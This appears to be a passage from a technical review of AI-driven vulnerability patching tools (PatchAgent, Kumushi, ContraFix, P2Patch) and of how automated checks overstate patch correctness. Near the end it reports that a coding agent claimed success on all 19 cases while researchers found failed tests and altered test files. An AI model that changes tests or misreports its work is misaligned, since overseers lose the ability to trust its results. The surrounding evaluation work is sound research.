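*PATCHAGENT*, by Yu, Guo and colleagues, describes an agent that receives a crashing input, a description of the vulnerability and the program's functional tests. The language model can view code, look up where a name is defined and submit a patch. PatchAgent then compiles the program, replays the crashing input and runs the tests. If any check fails, the model tries again. PatchAgent produced patches that passed these checks for 92% of 178 real vulnerabilities.

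A bug in WASM3, a program that runs WebAssembly code, shows why a crash report can mislead a model. WASM3 uses an instruction's number to look up an entry in a table. The lookup function computes the entry's address without checking that the number lies within the table, and nothing fails until a second function reads from that address. AddressSanitizer reports the second function, and the lookup function doesn't appear in the report's list of active calls. A basic agent without PatchAgent's improvements added a check to the second function. A human expert added it to the lookup function, where it protects every caller.

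This fix could take more work in a binary. The source code marks the lookup function as `inline`, a hint to the compiler to copy it into each function that calls it. If the compiler does so, the check is missing from each copy, and a patcher would have to find every copy.

In its patching task, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge similarly counted a patch as correct if it stopped the known crash and passed the project's functional tests. The contest gave automated systems the source code of large open-source projects, whereas DARPA's 2016 contest gave them only binaries. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finalists' systems found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. Under that standard, some of the 43 patches may be superficial.

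### How Kumushi looks for the root cause

Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, first examined why PatchAgent fails. They ran it ten times on each vulnerability and selected 24 that it never repaired. In nine cases, it never looked at the place where the developers made their fix. In nine others, it found the right line but edited a different one after reading more of the surrounding code. In the remaining six, it worked on the right line but its patches did not compile or did not stop the crash.

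They then built Kumushi, which gives the model a short list of likely functions before it starts. Kumushi works in four steps:

1. A fuzzer spends 12 hours making small changes to the crashing input and keeps the variants that still crash. These often reach the same defect by different routes. Kumushi records every function that runs on the way to each crash.
2. It adds functions from the AddressSanitizer report, functions close to these in the network of calls, and functions that use the same variables.
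3. It scores the candidates and gives the model the source code of the top 20.
4. The model explores the program and edits it. After each edit, Kumushi compiles the program, replays the original crash and runs the tests.

The score favors functions that several independent kinds of evidence point to. Kumushi groups related evidence into families. Within a family, the strongest item, with weight w₁, counts in full. A factor α reduces the others, and a cap c limits the total:

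> family score = min(c, w₁ + α(w₂ + w₃ + …))

Kumushi then combines the family scores s₁, s₂ and so on:

> final score = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

Wang and colleagues give an example for a use-after-free error, with α = 0.25. The function `do_close` appears in the crash trace, which has a weight of 0.85, and in the records of where the program released the memory (0.90) and allocated it (0.65). The two memory records belong to one family, which scores 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.65 ≈ 1.06, capped at 0.95. Combining this with the crash trace gives a final score of 1 − (1 − 0.85) × (1 − 0.95) = 0.9925. A function with only the crash trace would score 0.85, and one with only memory records could score at most 0.95.

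### What the automated checks could not distinguish

Wang and colleagues tested Kumushi on the 178 vulnerabilities from the PatchAgent study. They compared it with PatchAgent, with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, and with LoopRepair, which uses symbolic execution to choose where to patch. All four used the language model GPT-5.2. Patches that passed replay and the existing tests then faced another 12 hours of fuzzing:

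| Tool | Failed to compile, failed replay or failed tests | Passed these but failed fuzzing | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | 24 | 26 | 128 (71.9%) |
| LoopRepair | 173 | 1 | 4 (2.2%) |
| Codex | 4 | 21 | 153 (86.0%) |
| Kumushi | 3 | 23 | 152 (85.4%) |

Every patch in the third column would have passed the usual standard of replay and tests. Fuzzing rejected 17% of the PatchAgent patches that had passed both, 12% of Codex's and 13% of Kumushi's. The true share of bad patches may be slightly lower than these figures, because a fuzzer can also find an unrelated bug.

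LoopRepair's score mainly reflects problems with its symbolic execution engine, KLEE, which compiled for only 68 of the 178 cases and gave usable results for five. Codex and Kumushi were practically tied, but Kumushi cost an average of $4.02 per vulnerability, compared with $0.86 for Codex.

### How experts judged the patches that passed

Eight graduate students with experience in vulnerability research then reviewed the 305 patches from Codex and Kumushi that had passed everything. Three of them rated each patch independently, without knowing which tool had written it. A rater first reproduced the crash and worked out its root cause. The rater then decided whether the patch removed that cause or only the symptom, and wrote a justification. The developers' own patch served as a reference but not as the correct answer, since official fixes are often incomplete. The majority decided the final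 label:

| | Codex | Kumushi |
|---|---|---|
| Patches reviewed | 153 | 152 |
| Root-cause patches | 119 (77.8%) | 129 (84.9%) |
| Superficial patches | 34 (22.2%) | 23 (15.1%) |
| Patches with unrelated changes | 33 (21.6%) | 43 (28.3%) |

The difference in root-cause patches could be due to chance. For a more sensitive test, the raters compared the two tools' patches for the 144 vulnerabilities that both repaired. They preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and called 37 a tie. If the tools were equally good, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

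When both patches removed the root cause, the raters preferred the more precise one. At least half of Kumushi's 68 wins were over Codex patches that also removed the root cause, because Codex had only 34 superficial patches in total. Kumushi's model had also received written guidelines on what makes a good fix, while Codex had not, so some of Kumushi's advantage may come from these guidelines and not from the list of functions.

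On average, two raters gave the same label to 81% of Codex's patches and 86% of Kumushi's. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57 for Codex and 0.62 for Kumushi. The total of 57 superficial patches is therefore a reasonable estimate, not an exact count. The label also does not prove that an attack is still possible, because the raters judged the code and did not have to produce an input that defeated the patch.

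### A superficial patch in an audio library

The most common kind of superficial patch, accounting for 20 of the 57, adds a check exactly where the program crashed but doesn't fix the cause of the bad data. Codex wrote 13 of these and Kumushi wrote seven. Wang and colleagues describe one for libsndfile, a library that reads audio files.

One compressed audio format stores audio in blocks. Each block starts with four bytes per channel, and the rest consists of groups that also have four bytes per channel, or eight bytes for stereo. The decoding loop assumes that a block contains only whole groups. The block size comes from the file, but the function that sets up the decoder did not check that this size equals the starting bytes plus a whole number of groups. If it doesn't, the loop writes past the end of its buffer.

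In simplified form, the two tools made these changes:

```c
/* Codex, in the decoding loop */
if (position < capacity)
    samples[position] = value;

/* Kumushi, in the setup function */
group = 4 * channels;
if (block_size < group || (block_size - group) % group != 0)
    return BAD_FILE;
```

Both patches stop the loop from writing outside the buffer. However, Codex's version still accepts a file whose block size is inconsistent, so any other code that relies on the block size can still fail. Kumushi's version rejects the file before the decoder uses the block size. Codex had identified the correct condition but dropped it after reading more of the surrounding code.

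In another case, Codex found a root cause that Kumushi missed. The mruby compiler turns programs into bytecode, which an interpreter runs. A mistake in the compiler left a jump pointing to the wrong byte, and the interpreter crashed much later. Nothing in Kumushi's evidence linked the crash to the compiler, so Kumushi added a check in the interpreter. Codex wrote a disassembler, a tool that lists the instructions in compiled code, and noticed the wrong jump target. It then corrected the compiler.

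### ContraFix compares a crash with a nearby safe run

*CONTRAFIX* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for the condition that separates a crash from normal operation. A language model makes small changes to the crashing input until it has one version that still crashes the program and another that runs safely. The safe version must reach the same part of the code, because an input that the program rejects early gives no useful comparison. The tool then runs the program on both versions and records the values of relevant variables.

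Suppose the crashing run uses index 16 in an array of 16 entries, while the safe run uses index 15. ContraFix can propose the condition "index < capacity" and pass it to the model that writes the patch, along with the recorded values and a suggested location. The condition remains a hypothesis, because "index < 16" would also separate these two runs but would be wrong for an array of a different size.

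On SEC-Bench, a benchmark of 200 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, ContraFix repaired 184 (92%) using GPT-5-mini. A patch had to block the original input and pass the benchmark's tests to count as a repair, and ContraFix also checked patches against its other crashing variants. Across three trials of each configuration, the patch-writing model alone averaged 48.0%. Adding the comparison of runs raised the average to 74.8%, and then adding examples from earlier repairs raised it to 91.8%.

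Two experienced software engineering researchers then reviewed all 184 patches. They also reviewed the 150 accepted patches from Agenticrepair, the best competing system, which used the larger model GPT-5.2. They agreed on 84.8% of the patches before discussing the rest:

| Judgment | ContraFix | Agenticrepair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 107 (58.2%) | 47 (31.3%) |
| Incomplete or specific to the known input | 44 (23.9%) | 22 (14.7%) |
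| Rejects or changes valid behavior | 33 (17.9%) | 81 (54.0%) |

By this stricter standard, ContraFix correctly repaired 107 of the 200 vulnerabilities, or 53.5% instead of 92%. Liu and colleagues reviewed only the complete version of ContraFix, so it is unclear how much comparing runs increased the number of correct patches, as opposed to the number that passed.

One of the incomplete patches was for GPAC, a multimedia package. The known input made GPAC call a function that adds an entry to a table, and the patch added a check to that function. Other functions that change the same table also needed the check, but the patch did not add it to them. Microsoft's hand-made patch for Equation Editor had a similar gap.

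The review found a higher share of bad patches than the Kumushi study did, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Kumushi's patches had already passed a long fuzzing run, and its raters' main label covered only whether a patch fixed the root cause, so a patch that removed the defect but also rejected some valid files could still count as a root-cause patch.

### P2Patch attacks its own patches

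*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker can defeat a patch, instead of relying on expert judgment. One agent finds an input that exploits the vulnerability, and a second agent writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then attacks the patched program through the same vulnerability. If it succeeds, the second agent improves the patch. This process runs for at most four rounds, and the final patch must block every attack found.

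Separate software runs each attack and records whether it worked, failed or gave no clear result. A timeout, failed build or missing harness counts as unclear. Without this rule, a patch that broke the test setup would look like a successful repair. The software also stops the patching agent from altering the attack files and the attacking agent from weakening the program.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tested P2Patch on 101 vulnerabilities, 60 in Java programs and 41 in C or C++. In 41 runs (41%), the attacking agent defeated a patch that had blocked the first attack. It found 68 further attacks in total, and in four runs it was still succeeding in the last round. P2Patch ruled out exact repeats but did not verify that each new attack was different in substance, so 41% is an upper limit on how often the agent found a truly different attack.

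The researchers had also written 390 attacks that neither agent could see. Of these, 324 fail against the developers' official fix and 66 still work. They compared P2Patch with the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writing one patch from a description of the vulnerability, and with a version that stopped after blocking the first attack:

| Average share of hidden attacks blocked | One patch from a description | First attack only | P2Patch |
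|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the official fix blocks | 78.1% | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Attacks that the official fix misses | 42.1% | 47.1% | 62.5% |

The gain from the first attack could be due to chance, but the further gain from the later rounds is statistically significant. In one case, the first attack led to a narrower patch because the model repaired only the route it had seen, whereas the model working from a description had covered more.

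P2Patch scored the same as the single patch on 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities when tested against attacks that the official fix blocks. It blocked all such attacks for 76 vulnerabilities, compared with 65 for the single patch. The extra work raised the average cost from $0.45 to $2.09.

Iranmanesh and colleagues also used the hidden attacks to test other tools. LoopRepair had patched 30 of 40 vulnerabilities when judged by replaying a single crashing input. Of the 39 vulnerabilities that the researchers could score, only 10 had a LoopRepair patch that resisted every hidden attack the official fix blocks.

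For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, the official fix itself left a gap that at least one attack could still exploit. The developers later closed 14 of these gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. This matters for binaries because Match & Mend and RLPatch transplant official fixes, and the models in SCRIBE's trial copied them, so even a perfect copy would reproduce any gap in the original.

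### A general coding agent and the specialized designs

Xu and colleagues tested whether the design of a patching system affects its success. They used 19 Java vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge and gave every system the code change that had introduced each vulnerability. This is a considerable hint that the owner of an old binary would not normally have.

| Design | With GPT-5 | With Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
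|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of steps | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| One specialized agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Several specialized agents | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | not tested | 16 of 19 |

The specialized agents work with a set of tools for tasks such as searching and editing code. Claude Code can also write and run its own scripts, which Xu and colleagues suggest explains its lead. The same ability helped Codex in the mruby case. With only 19 cases, the difference between 16 and 13 may be due to chance. The scores come from replay and functional tests, so they don't show which design removes more root causes.

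Claude Code reported success on all 19. When Xu and colleagues ran the tests themselves, they found three cases in which the program failed a functional test or the agent had changed the test files. In one failed repair of the ZooKeeper server software, the agent stopped before checking its patch against all the known attack inputs. SemaPLC avoids this problem by allowing only its own software to mark a program as finished.

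### Patches that break a function

A patch can also stop a function from working, open a new vulnerability or make the program miss a deadline. Broken functions are the best documented of these faults. In the ContraFix review, 33 of ContraFix's 184 accepted patches and 81 of Agenticrepair's 150 broke a function, though all had passed the benchmark's tests.

Liu and colleagues describe one such patch in OpenJPEG, an image library. In one image format, the file begins with a width, a height and a maximum brightness value, which may be on one line or spread over several. ContraFix's patch rejected every file that didn't have all three on one line. This blocked the attack but also some legitimate images.

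A patch to a PLC's network software could make the same mistake by refusing an unusual but valid command. Engineers might not notice until the plant needed that command. Liu and colleagues recommend testing patches with valid inputs that are similar to the attack input, since ordinary tests may not include them.

Tests can also reject a good patch. On a second benchmark, with programs in Go, Python and JavaScript, ContraFix failed on 59 of 225 vulnerabilities. In ten of these, its patch was consistent with the developers' fix, but an old test required the earlier behavior, such as accepting malformed input. The engineer then has to decide whether the patch or the test is wrong, as with the FFmpeg fix that VeriBin flagged.

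### New vulnerabilities are harder to count

Neither the Kumushi raters nor the ContraFix reviewers had a separate category for patches that introduce a new vulnerability. In the Kumushi study, 76 of the 305 patches (25%) contained changes unrelated to the defect, which is indirect evidence of the risk. These changes were about as common in root-cause patches as in superficial ones. Wang and colleagues warn that such changes can introduce faults, but did not count how many did.

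In the P2Patch study, two reviewers examined every patch that had passed the automated checks. They looked for new security risks, weakened protections, unintended changes to functions and tampering with tests. They rejected one patch by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 by GPT-5.6-luna. This difference shows that the risk of a harmful patch depends heavily on the model. The totals combine all the reasons for rejection, so they don't show how often a patch opened a new vulnerability.

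*Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) treats broken functions and new weaknesses as separate outcomes. It uses three versions of a course-management web application, written in PHP, JavaScript and Python. Before any repair, all 37 functional tests pass and all 26 security tests fail. ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 then try to fix each failing security test, with a limit of one or two attempts. After each attempt, Cheng reruns that test and all the functional tests for the application.

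This design can clearly reveal a broken function, because a test that used to pass will fail. But it covers only the functions that have tests, and the JavaScript version has only eight. New vulnerabilities are harder to detect this way because all the security tests already fail on the original application, so a failure after a patch doesn't mean the patch caused it. Cheng therefore also searches for vulnerabilities again after the repair. The result depends on how reliable that search is, and Cheng notes that detection reports can miss real flaws and raise false alarms.

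Repairing a binary can also corrupt memory when the decompiled code is recompiled, even if the fix itself is correct. None of these source-code studies measures that risk.

### What a 92.4% remediation rate counts

*Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* (Abtahi and Azim, 2025) studies software closer to that of industrial devices. GPT-4 writes small firmware programs for FreeRTOS, an operating system for devices that must respond on time. The programs run in QEMU, which emulates the hardware on an ordinary computer. The researchers send the programs random inputs, check the logs for signs of trouble and run tools that look for errors in the source code. GPT-4 then writes patches for the problems found, and the tests run again.

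With help from three specialized agents, this process reached a "vulnerability remediation rate" of 92.4%, compared with 67.3% for GPT-4 alone. The rate is the share of identified vulnerabilities that were fixed. Abtahi and Azim do not report how many were identified or fixed, so the sample size is unknown.

The formula also leaves out any vulnerability that the tools missed or that a patch introduced unnoticed. Suppose a program has 20 vulnerabilities and the tools find ten. If GPT-4 fixes nine of those and adds two that the tools miss, the rate is 90%, but the program now has 13 vulnerabilities. Fuzzing could have missed some because the researchers mainly searched the logs for telltale text such as "overflow", and a stray write may not produce any message.

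The comparison with GPT-4 alone has a similar problem. One of the added agents specializes in finding threats, so the two rates may refer to different lists of vulnerabilities. Because GPT-4 had just written all the firmware, the study doesn't show how well the model would repair a vendor's old code, with or without the source.

### Missed deadlines

Abtahi and Azim also found that the longest time a critical task took was 12.8 milliseconds in firmware from GPT-4 alone and 8.6 milliseconds with all the agents. The variation in running time fell from 345 to 195 microseconds.

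Security patches may still slow the firmware down despite these improvements. One of the agents was assigned to make the firmware faster, and its gains may have hidden the time that new checks added. The 8.6 milliseconds is only the longest time observed, and a rare combination of events could take longer. Abtahi and Azim acknowledge that an emulator cannot fully reproduce the timing of a real device, and plan to test on physical boards.

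The evaluations of Kumushi, ContraFix and P2Patch do not measure how much their patches slow a program down. The best timing evidence comes from the tests of ICSPatch and RLPatch on real PLCs, but those tools' patches came from templates and vendor fixes. A language model might choose a slower fix, such as a check inside a loop that runs thousands of times per scan cycle.
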